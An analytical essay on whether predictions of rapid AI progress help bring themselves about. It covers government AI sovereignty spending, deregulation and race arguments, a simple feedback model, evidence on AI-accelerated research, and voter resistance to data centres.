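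The strategies promised very different futures. Broadly, American officials trusted companies and free markets, while the Chinese government also wanted AI to help it govern society. France emphasised ethics and the public good, and Germany hoped to strengthen its manufacturers. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that the strategies help to create these futures because governments back them with money and rules. Their comparison covers what governments wrote, so it can't show how much of the money would have been spent anyway. But it shows that governments feared being left behind long before developers began to predict AGI within a few years.

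### What governments are paying for

Much of the recent public spending on AI is meant to support AI sovereignty, a country's ability to build, run or secure access to AI without depending on a foreign company or government. The table lists the sums and reasons given in official announcements. In 2026, Britain and Canada were carrying out their plans, while the EU's member states still had to agree on the next EU budget.

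| Plan | Money | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| EU: InvestAI, February 2025 | €200 billion, mostly private, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" | To make Europe a leader in AI |
| EU: proposed Competitiveness Fund, 2028–2034 | About €409 billion with the research programme Horizon Europe; AI is one of many fields | Competitiveness and independence |
| UK: Sovereign AI Unit, June 2025 | Up to £500 million | To own part of the most advanced AI industry, not just buy from it |
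| Canada: Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, December 2024 | Up to C$2 billion over five years | Computing power for Canadian researchers and companies |
| Canada: federal budget, November 2025 | C$926 million over five years, mostly from money already set aside | Public computing power under Canadian control |

InvestAI's €200 billion total does not measure how much European governments changed their budgets. Companies and investors said they would spend about €150 billion of it, and the Commission planned to take its own first contribution from existing programmes. The plan may still have attracted some new investment.

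In its AI Continent plan of April 2025, the European Commission wrote that the next generation of AI models was expected to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", as Shrishak and Birhane point out. It also aimed to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and to build up to five gigafactories, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. The prediction matters most for the gigafactories, because they are large enough to train very capable models. A government that expected AI to stay much the same could manage with smaller centres that run existing models.

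Building too many data centres would waste electricity as well as money. Data centres used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and 48 percent of the electricity in the area around Dublin in 2023. Shrishak and Birhane cite these figures as part of the harm done by policies based on speculation. The electricity use is justified if the data centres are useful, so their argument depends on whether the Commission has overestimated future demand. The shortage of computing power that cloud companies reported in 2026 suggests that it has not so far.

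In late 2025 the Canadian government held a short consultation, which it called a "National Sprint", on its AI strategy. Critics objected to the process more than to the forecast. Researchers and others signed an open letter, reported by Citizen Lab (2025), that rejected the sprint and asked for more time and a more representative task force. Fear of being late can affect a policy before any money is spent, by leaving less time to ask whether the policy is a good idea.

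None of these plans could let a country match the United States. The four biggest American builders planned to spend about $2 billion a day in 2026, so Britain's £500 million equals roughly eight hours of their spending. That money can buy shares in promising companies or computing time for universities. A middle-sized country that wants guaranteed use of the best models will probably need an agreement with an American company and the American government.

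European leaders had reasons for wanting independence that were unrelated to when AGI might arrive. In September 2025, von der Leyen told the European Parliament why the EU would invest in digital and clean technology: "We have seen how dependencies can be used against us" (Science|Business, *Europe's independence hinges on innovation, von der Leyen says*). Four months earlier, she had spoken of Russia's "energy blackmail". The Commission itself depends on American companies. Its internal AI tool, GPT@EC, runs on cloud contracts with Amazon and Microsoft, for which it paid nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024, according to Shrishak and Birhane.

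### The June 2026 access block

The danger of depending on American AI became real on 12 June 2026, when the Trump administration banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic had to cut off all users outside the United States, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. The order came with little warning and surprised the industry, as Birchall (2026) reports in *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*.

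The timing was especially awkward for the Commission. Two weeks earlier, its officials had been due to visit Anthropic in San Francisco to ask for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Mythos can find unknown weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. A bank or government with access to such a model can find and repair the weaknesses in its systems first, while one without access has to hope that nobody else finds them.

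A European minister could therefore support more spending on AI in July 2026 without believing any prediction by Amodei or Altman. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year of losing access to American models, and that this would cost its economy €5 billion. A domestic substitute would be worth up to €500 million a year if it prevented the whole loss, and €250 million if it prevented half. The June order probably raised most governments' estimates of the chance of losing access. Predictions still affect the estimated cost, because losing access would cost more if AI were about to do much more of a country's work.

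The order was partly a response to what people expected AI to make possible. Anthropic had at first limited both models to selected users while it assessed how well they could find and exploit security flaws. Abiri recounts that Amodei had also warned the US Senate in July 2023 of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. The order came about six weeks before those three years were up. The government evidently took the danger seriously, though this doesn't prove that the threat was as grave as Amodei had predicted. Developers can persuade a government that AI is a matter of national security without controlling how it responds. Anthropic lost its foreign customers for both models because of this order.

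The Commission said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. Von der Leyen emphasised cooperation more when she met G7 leaders and Amodei the following Wednesday. She said it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to be able to "safely use the best AI models", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*. She was asking for reliable access, which new European data centres could not provide by themselves. The centres could run European or open-weight models, but they would use American chips, which Washington could also restrict.

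### "Mutually assured deregulation"

A government can also respond to fear of falling behind by changing its rules, which requires almost no spending at first. In the United States, opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would help China. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race", said that America should "outrace them in innovation", not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Trump had already cancelled Joe Biden's order on AI, calling its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American leadership.

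Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice." A country gives up safety rules now because it believes winning the race will make it safer later. If every country reasons this way, they all end up with dangerous AI and few rules, which is the "mutually assured deregulation" of the title. Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, regulation slows developers considerably, and the extra speed improves national security overall.

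Abiri's best evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A lead that disappears so quickly seems a poor reason to give up permanent protections. But the same figures could support Cruz. If America is only six months ahead, a rule that delays each model by three months would halve its lead, while the same delay would hardly matter if the lead were five years.

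So the disagreement is mostly about how much a short lead is worth. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a group of people who think it could be worth almost everything. They expect AI to eventually do most AI research itself, so that whoever gets there first improves faster than everyone else and a small lead keeps growing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and Amodei has written that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage. Someone who expects AI to keep spreading quickly from one developer to the next has much less reason to accept Abiri's sacrifice.

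The second assumption is harder to judge. Abiri notes that companies report smoother development under well-designed rules, and that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. But companies with good experiences may be more willing to report them, and the car industry had decades to adapt. A rule's effect also depends on what it requires. Publishing a safety plan might take a few people a few weeks, while waiting for a government licence could delay a model for months.

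On the third, Abiri argues that fewer rules would make cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons easier in the near and medium term, and could later lead a country to deploy AI that it can't control. Winning the race would not remove these dangers, because a terrorist could misuse an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

The race has not always persuaded Congress to block regulation, though Abiri calls it "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill containing a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The ban's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, and even Cruz voted to remove it. In December 2025 Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The historian Niall Ferguson wrote in June 2026 that neither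 the race between companies nor the one between the superpowers was "in any meaningful sense regulated", and he counted only money and physical limits as real constraints (Ferguson, 2026).

The race can also be an argument for rules, such as the model testing and chip export controls that Anthropic requested in 2025. The June 2026 order, one of the harshest restrictions any government had placed on an AI product, came from an administration that says regulation threatens American leadership. The race argument therefore seems to work mainly against rules that slow American developers at home and for rules that keep their technology from foreigners.

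China may have loosened its own rules for similar reasons. A draft of its 2023 rules on generative AI would have required companies to get a licence before offering a service. The final version dropped this requirement and an unrealistic demand that all content be accurate, but kept strict censorship, security assessments and the registration of algorithms. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this leniency could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over Western ones. Abiri admits that the evidence is circumstantial, since Beijing does not publish its internal debates, and the government may just have wanted a new industry to grow.

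### Has Europe followed?

The EU's AI Act, a broad law regulating AI, was adopted in 2024. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to delay the law's main obligations by two years. They said unclear and overlapping rules put Europe's AI ambitions at risk. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring and credit decisions, by up to 16 months.

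Campaigners had opposed any delay from the start. 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) cited research on how large technology companies had weakened the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Catelijne Muller, who signed a separate letter defending the code, rejected "the false narrative that regulation stifles innovation" in ALLAI's *Open Letter*. Campaigners went on to oppose the omnibus itself in several letters, including Amnesty International's *Open Letter*.

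The reasoning in Brussels only partly resembled the American reasoning. Europeans and Americans both worried about losing to foreign competitors, and Vice President JD Vance had told Europeans in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". But European companies complained more about cost and confusion than about China. The technical standards on how to comply were also late, which gave the Commission a practical reason for delay. It might have proposed the same delay even if nobody had predicted AGI.

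The EU also kept its rules for the most powerful models, which are the rules most relevant to predictions of AGI. They began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Just before that date, it set up a team of 38 people in response to AI risks (McNeil, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, 2026). After the June 2026 order, the Commission had said that Europe's existing laws on AI and cybersecurity could help Europe manage such risks on its own terms (Bertuzzi). Fear of depending on a foreign power had become an argument for regulation in Brussels, unlike the fear of foreign rivals that had been used to argue against it in Washington.

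### How real is the race with China?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the US–China AI race is in important respects a fiction. The two countries do compete over chips, exports and military technology. The fictional part, he argues, is that both are rushing to build superintelligence because the first to do so will gain permanent power over the other. He also argues that this story could create the race it describes.

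In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that a leader in AI may at some point be able to keep its lead indefinitely. He objects to treating this as an established fact and to assuming that China is already acting on it.

China's public plans offer evidence both for and against the view that it is racing to build superintelligence. In 2017 its government set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. President Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in critical AI technologies, and at a meeting in April 2025 he urged them to master advanced chips and basic software. The official summary of that meeting also includes an instruction to focus on applications. That August the government set targets for spreading AI through the economy, including more than 70 percent adoption of certain AI products and agents by 2027.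 A country can pursue all of these goals without trying to be the first to build superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing" to build it.

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Trump has written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 compared AI to the space race. An article in Lawfare objects that AI has no obvious end point like the Moon landing. Countries will keep improving AI for as long as it is useful, so a lead in any one year may not decide much.

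Those who take the race seriously reply that AI could change the balance of power even if the race has no finish line. Amadori and colleagues list the expected military advantages, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, coordinated swarms of drones and much better missile defence. Even a temporary lead in some of these could matter in a war over Taiwan. But according to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed country could find countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

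The story of a race could come true because people believe it, much as Merton's two countries go to war because they expect to. American officials expect China to race, so they restrict its access to chips. Chinese officials see the restrictions as an attempt to hold China back, so they spend more on their own chips and models, which Americans take as proof that China is racing. Some of these steps have happened. The United States imposed broad controls on chip exports in October 2022. Nine months later, China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of "maliciously obstructing" others' technological development.

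However, China already aimed to lead in AI by 2030 before the controls were imposed, and it would have wanted its own chips eventually. The controls more likely made China pursue those chips more urgently than caused it to pursue them at all. They may also have slowed Chinese developers by keeping the best chips from them, in which case the American response hindered China's ability to race even as it increased its desire to do so.

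Rendall and colleagues point out a further danger if both governments come to believe the boldest predictions. States have sometimes attacked first when they feared a rival was about to gain decisive power. At present most leaders probably regard superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them careless about safety but also gives them little reason to bomb a data centre. A government convinced that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might take much greater risks to stop it. Developers who want governments to take superintelligence seriously therefore have some reason to put more stress on the danger that nobody could control it, which threatens both countries, than on the power it might give whoever builds it first.

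## Do predictions of fast AI progress help make themselves true?

If the utility builds its power plant, the data centre opens and a developer trains a better model there, Musk's prediction will have helped to speed up AI, but perhaps by only a few days.

A simple model shows what we would need to know. Suppose a capability would arrive in *T*₀ years if nobody published a forecast, and a public forecast says it will take *F* years. It then arrives in

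*T* = *T*₀ − *b*(*T*₀ − *F*)

years, where *b* is the feedback coefficient. If *T*₀ is 12 and the forecast says 4, the result depends on *b* as follows:

| *b* | Capability arrives in | Effect of the forecast | Forecast too early by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 8 years sooner | 0 years |
| 0.5 | 8 years | 4 years sooner | 4 years |
| 0 | 12 years | None | 8 years |
| −0.25 | 14 years | 2 years later | 10 years |

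When *b* is 0.5, the forecast brings the capability forward by four years but is still four years too early. A forecast can therefore speed up progress a great deal and still be wrong. Its error is (1 − *b*)(*T*₀ − *F*) years, which is zero only if *b* is 1 or the forecast would have been right anyway.

But nobody can observe *T*₀. If the capability arrives in eight years, *T*₀ may have been 12 and *b* 0.5, or *T*₀ may have been 8 and *b* zero. To tell these cases apart, we have to look at how a prediction could speed up AI and check each step.

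### Can a public prediction be correct?

Two papers from 1954 showed that a public forecast can be accurate even if people react to it. Herbert Simon, in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, considered a pollster whose published figure for a candidate changes how people vote. The result can't be lower than a published figure of 0 percent or higher than one of 100 percent, so if it changes smoothly with the published figure, the two must be equal at some point in that range. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani reached a similar conclusion about economic forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*.

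The condition that reactions change smoothly is important because an abrupt change can make every public forecast wrong. Suppose that any forecast of AGI in less than eight years alarms governments so much that AGI takes 15 years, while a forecast of eight years or more leaves developers free to finish in five. Then no public forecast can be right. If governments instead respond gradually, so that AGI takes 15 − *F*/2 years after a forecast of *F* years, a forecast of ten years comes true.

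These results show that a correct forecast can exist, but finding it requires knowing how everyone will react. In the one-line model with *b* at 0.5, the only correct forecast is 12 years. A forecaster who said 4 years and then realised the capability would take 8 might change the forecast to 8. That would weaken the forecast's effect and delay the capability to 10 years, and further corrections would bring both numbers closer to 12. An over-optimistic forecast therefore keeps its full effect only if people go on believing it, although any data centres they have already built would remain.

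Donald MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) describes a theory that changed what it described. The Black–Scholes formula gives a price for options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. When an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, market prices could differ from the formula's by 30 or 40 percent. Traders began carrying sheets of the formula's prices and looking for options that seemed cheap or expensive by comparison. By the late 1970s the typical gap was about 2 percent, although cheaper trading also helped narrow it. After the 1987 stock market crash, prices moved away from the formula again.

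MacKenzie distinguishes a model that people only use from one whose use makes the world more like the model. A developer could base every budget, and its hiring and spending, on a four-year timeline without making AGI arrive any closer to that date. The value of *b* would be positive only if using the timeline did bring AGI's arrival closer to that date.

### Moore's law

Sarma and colleagues argue that AI forecasts affect what they predict. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may accelerate development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Their main precedent is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years.

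In the 1990s, the US Semiconductor Industry Association used Moore's law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which turned the forecast into a schedule. Making smaller components requires new lenses, light sources, chemicals and design software, usually from different companies and all at about the same time. A lens maker that finishes three years early has no one to sell to, and it may lose customers if it finishes three years late. The shared schedule let each supplier invest knowing roughly when the others planned to be ready.

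In 1996, Gordon Moore called Moore's law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy." He explained that everyone in the industry knew companies would fall behind if they didn't keep up with the pace the law predicted.

But chips would probably have improved quickly without the prediction. For decades, smaller transistors were faster, cheaper to make and used less power, and customers wanted all three. The trend began before Moore described it, then continued for more than 25 years before the roadmaps existed. Moore also revised the forecast to fit the industry, so a close match between the two is weak evidence that the industry was following the forecast. Intel knew the schedule as well as anyone, but once the physics became harder, it took about five years, rather than two, to move from one generation of chips to the next in the late 2010s.

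The chip industry's roadmaps probably saved time by helping suppliers coordinate, but nobody can say how much, because there was no comparable industry without roadmaps to measure against. AI timelines are less useful for coordination. Chip roadmaps specified what lens makers needed to build and when, whereas a forecast such as "AGI by 2030" gives an electric utility only a date. AI developers also keep many of their technical plans secret, so their suppliers have to plan around orders and contracts.

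### Does money buy capability?

A prediction that attracts investment can make AI arrive sooner only if the money helps developers build better models. Much of the money buys computing power. Suppose a capability needs 12 more doublings of computing power, and without any forecast computing power would double once a year. Suppose also that algorithms improve in step with computing power. If a forecast of four years makes computing power grow faster, the effect is:

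| Yearly growth in computing power | Capability arrives in | Implied *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 years | 0 |
| 3 times | 7.6 years | 0.55 |
| 4 times | 6 years | 0.75 |
| 8 times | 4 years | 1 |

For the forecast to come exactly true, computing power would have to grow eightfold every year for four years. Even doubling the number of chips and using each twice as efficiently would provide only a fourfold increase each year.

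In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate how slower growth in computing power would affect AI progress. They argue that the experiments that improve algorithms also need computing power, so a slowdown would delay better algorithms too. Using OpenAI's projection of its own computing power, they calculate that AI able to do month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability would arrive seven years later than if the past trend continued. Their model assumes that AI can't speed up its own development without more computing power. If it can, the delay could be much shorter.

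A more direct example came in October 2026, when Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend on the company's internal capability index. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company credited more computing power and organisational investment. This suggests that money can buy capability gains faster than the trend, but the company's explanation doesn't show how much of the gain came from chips rather than better management.

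It also doesn't show that the money came from people who believed a prediction, since much of the money comes from customers. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power, which produces better models and more revenue. A law firm that pays for AI because it drafts contracts well helps finance the next model, even if the firm has no opinion about AGI.

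Jasjeet Sekhon, head of strategy at Google DeepMind, said in August 2026 that AI revenue could not yet support the industry's capital spending. He told a conference in Berkeley that the core investment case was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself, according to *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注* (Bao, 2026). He called the spending the largest scientific bet in the history of civilisation and said it seemed unwise to bet against recursive self-improvement. At the same event, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that it would arrive in 2027 or 2028.

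Few executives have linked spending to a forecast so plainly, and it was awkward for Sekhon to admit that revenue was too low. But Alphabet justified the same spending to its shareholders mostly by citing customer demand. A company that acts on its own forecast also might have spent the same amount if nobody had published a forecast. In the one-line model, *T*₀ already includes spending based on a private belief. The coefficient *b* covers only the extra spending that publication causes, for example by making outside lenders more willing to lend or leading rivals to match Google.

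### Does AI speed up AI research?

If AI helps to build better AI, early spending could have a growing effect, because developers who finish a model a year sooner can start using it to build the next one that much earlier.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after an eleven-week investigation using internal data and about fifteen interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI systems twice as quickly, omitting the phrase "well-specified tasks".

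METR based the estimate on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to the tests than others do.

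METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

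Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the investigation. Her estimate has three steps:

1. Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
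2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress depends on the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first. After several months of faster progress, they may need about ten times as much labour to maintain the pace.

Anthropic's staff informally reported about a twelvefold improvement, which is close to Cotra's result. But people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and the calculation depends heavily on the second step.

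Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions how much of the acceleration is due to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments too. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiments use separate computing power. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs triple, the rate of progress also triples, and the added compute for experiments accounts for nearly half of the speedup. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

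This objection makes investment more important to the feedback coefficient. If Anthropic's faster progress depended on buying more computing power for experiments, investors could speed up AI research by funding such purchases. If the progress came almost entirely from AI assistance, it might have needed less new money.

Other developers have reported less acceleration, or reported it less clearly. A main finding of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The report treats automated AI research as a risk, so the company may have had some reason to be cautious about reporting acceleration. In an interview that The News International published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building newer models a major factor in recent gains. The company may have changed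 its view as its models improved, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting help with parts of the work that did not speed up the whole process in October.

METR's tests of public models also show rapid progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in earlier work covering 2019 to early 2025. The human completion times this measure relies on are uncertain, because METR has few human attempts at some tasks and no successful ones at others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, although the task lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

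*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that AI does much worse on ordinary research inside companies than its test scores suggest. Naam compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates, based on test scores, of how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. At 80 percent reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the test scores suggested a limit of 33 hours, for example, OpenAI's data would suggest about one hour. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the estimates implied. The tests may therefore exaggerate how much AI can already help with research, even if they correctly show that it is improving quickly.

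None of this evidence connects the progress to a prediction. Developers would use AI to write code and run experiments even if nobody had forecast AGI, because it saves them time. AI-assisted research therefore shortens *T*₀ as well, so predictions can save less time. If *T*₀ falls from 12 years to 6, a forecast that the capability will arrive in four years can bring it forward by at most two years, unless *b* is above 1.

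### The same trends may explain both

A more basic objection is that predictions and progress may have a common cause. Suppose AI models' test scores rise quickly. In response, a developer's chief executive predicts AGI in four years, and a cloud company orders more chips. AI then improves rapidly. The prediction appears to have helped, but the cloud company would have ordered the chips without it.

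This explanation works well for companies that can judge AI for themselves. Google has its own researchers and test results, and it knows how many cloud customers are waiting. It works less well for a pension fund or a minister, who may know about the trend only because a developer has said where it is going. In their case, the trend could lead to spending partly through the prediction. People with the same public information also reached very different conclusions. Most AI researchers surveyed in 2023, for example, did not expect machines to outperform people at every task soon, even though they could see the trend.

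The years before ChatGPT offer a better test, because AI developers had few customers, so investors had to rely more on expectations. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which said the money would support its effort to build AGI. Microsoft then built a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips for OpenAI to train its models. The ambitious goal came first, followed by money, chips and better models, which is the order a self-fulfilling prediction would require.

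But in an internal email in June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, gave another reason for the investment. He warned the company's leaders that Microsoft was several years behind its competitors in large-scale machine learning. The email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott was more worried about what Google could already do than about when AGI would arrive. A rival's visible progress may therefore have been enough to cause the fear of being left behind, without any prediction.

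A cleaner test would require a forecast to change for a reason unrelated to AI's progress. For example, if a prominent forecaster moved a date by five years after finding an arithmetic error, researchers could check whether investors or governments then changed their plans. They would learn less from counting how many forecasters agree. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so they may all make the same mistake.

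### What money cannot hurry

Even if everyone believed a forecast, they might not be able to act on it fast enough. A power plant that takes four years to build cannot help AGI arrive in two. A very early forecast may therefore have a smaller *b* than a moderately early one, because it leaves less time to build before the predicted date. It could still lead developers to move some of their existing chips from serving customers to research.

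The supply of chips is also limited, because new factories for the most advanced ones take years to build. Until they open, companies that rush to buy chips will partly bid up the price of the same supply. One developer may get ahead by paying more, but if its chips would otherwise have gone to an equally capable rival, AI as a whole may progress no faster.

Financing can also run out before the chips produce enough revenue to pay for more, an "air pocket" that Sekhon warned the industry could hit. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes a chain in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes AI more capable, and more capable AI may raise productivity. Investors then decide how much more to provide based partly on the productivity they expect. Each part can move at a different speed, so money can arrive years before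 any gain in productivity. Herrera's framework is conceptual and doesn't estimate the length of this delay. If investors lose patience before the gains arrive, a forecast that sped up construction at first may do little to support later spending.

The last limit is ideas. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the speed-up as evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop AI from accelerating research at all. But Davidson thinks such a shortage could appear later. Some useful algorithms may work only in very large models, so researchers might not discover them until someone can afford to train a model that large. More money would help, but the chips and the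 power plant would still take time to build.

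## When predictions provoke resistance, precaution or disappointment

The utility's power plant may also never open, because people who live near the planned data centre can vote against it. Such resistance can make a prediction less likely to come true. A prediction can also frighten developers or governments into slowing AI down, or disappoint investors so badly that they stop funding it. Any of these reactions would lower the feedback coefficient, and a strong enough one could make it negative.

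### The votes against data centres

In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, approved four rezonings that opened about 546 acres of rural land to data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four to a vote. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but in November about 80 percent of voters still chose to overturn each rezoning.

In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) counted 47 local measures on data centres that voters in 10 states decided on 3 November. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring a public hearing before large industrial projects are approved. Other counts are slightly lower, such as CNBC's 41, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

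People objected most to data centres when the project was specific or close to home. Restrictions won an average of 79 percent in votes on a specific project, but only 51 percent in votes on planning procedures that didn't mention data centres. A Stockton University poll that Lundry cites found a similar pattern in New Jersey, where voters split 40 to 40 percent on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52 percent opposed them in the state and 65 percent in their own town.

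In a national survey that OpenAI paid for, voters' most common concern about data centres was higher electricity bills, which 23 percent named. Another 15 percent named harms from AI, 15 percent strain on the grid and 13 percent water use. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds air pollution to these concerns and traces much of the opposition that other builders now face to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from a site run by Musk's company xAI.

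Only the 15 percent who named harms from AI could have been reacting to developers' predictions, and even they may have meant present harms. Most of the others would probably have opposed any large industrial project that raised their bills, such as a steelworks. Predictions contributed to the opposition less directly, by encouraging companies to build so much so quickly, and a voter in Wilmington could object to that construction without having heard of AGI.

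So far the votes have probably delayed AI very little. A company that Wilmington turns away can build in another county, and the four biggest builders were already spending about $2 billion a day. States could slow AI much more than towns can. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after calling for a halt to new data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions. The state's new senator, James Talarico, wants to end a tax exemption projected to cost $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

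It is less clear how many people chose a candidate because of data centres. The OpenAI-funded survey asked half its respondents how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". The other half could first say that these positions had not influenced them at all, and only 33 percent of that group reported any influence. But opposition to nearby data centres had already reached 73 to 74 percent in April, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, so politicians in both parties have a reason to keep listening to opponents.

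### Do early dates alarm people?

If developers' timelines directly provoked resistance, people who heard an earlier date should worry more and ask for more protection. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug*, Menon and Zhang (2025) tested this with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, teachers and nurses. One group read that this would happen by 2026, another by 2030 and the third by 2060. A control group received no date.

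Earlier dates generally did not make readers more concerned about job losses or more likely to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, they found that reading any forecast raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change which policies people wanted.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) found that only the 2060 forecast, taken alone, significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that people may have found the distant date easier to believe. If so, an early date makes the danger seem more urgent but the forecaster less credible. The experiment did not measure credibility, so this explanation remains a guess.

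The result does not rule out a small effect. Four equal groups would have about 610 people each, and a comparison of two groups that size can easily miss a difference of five percentage points. Participants also answered before AI agents could work alone for many hours, so a forecast for two years ahead might sound more plausible now.

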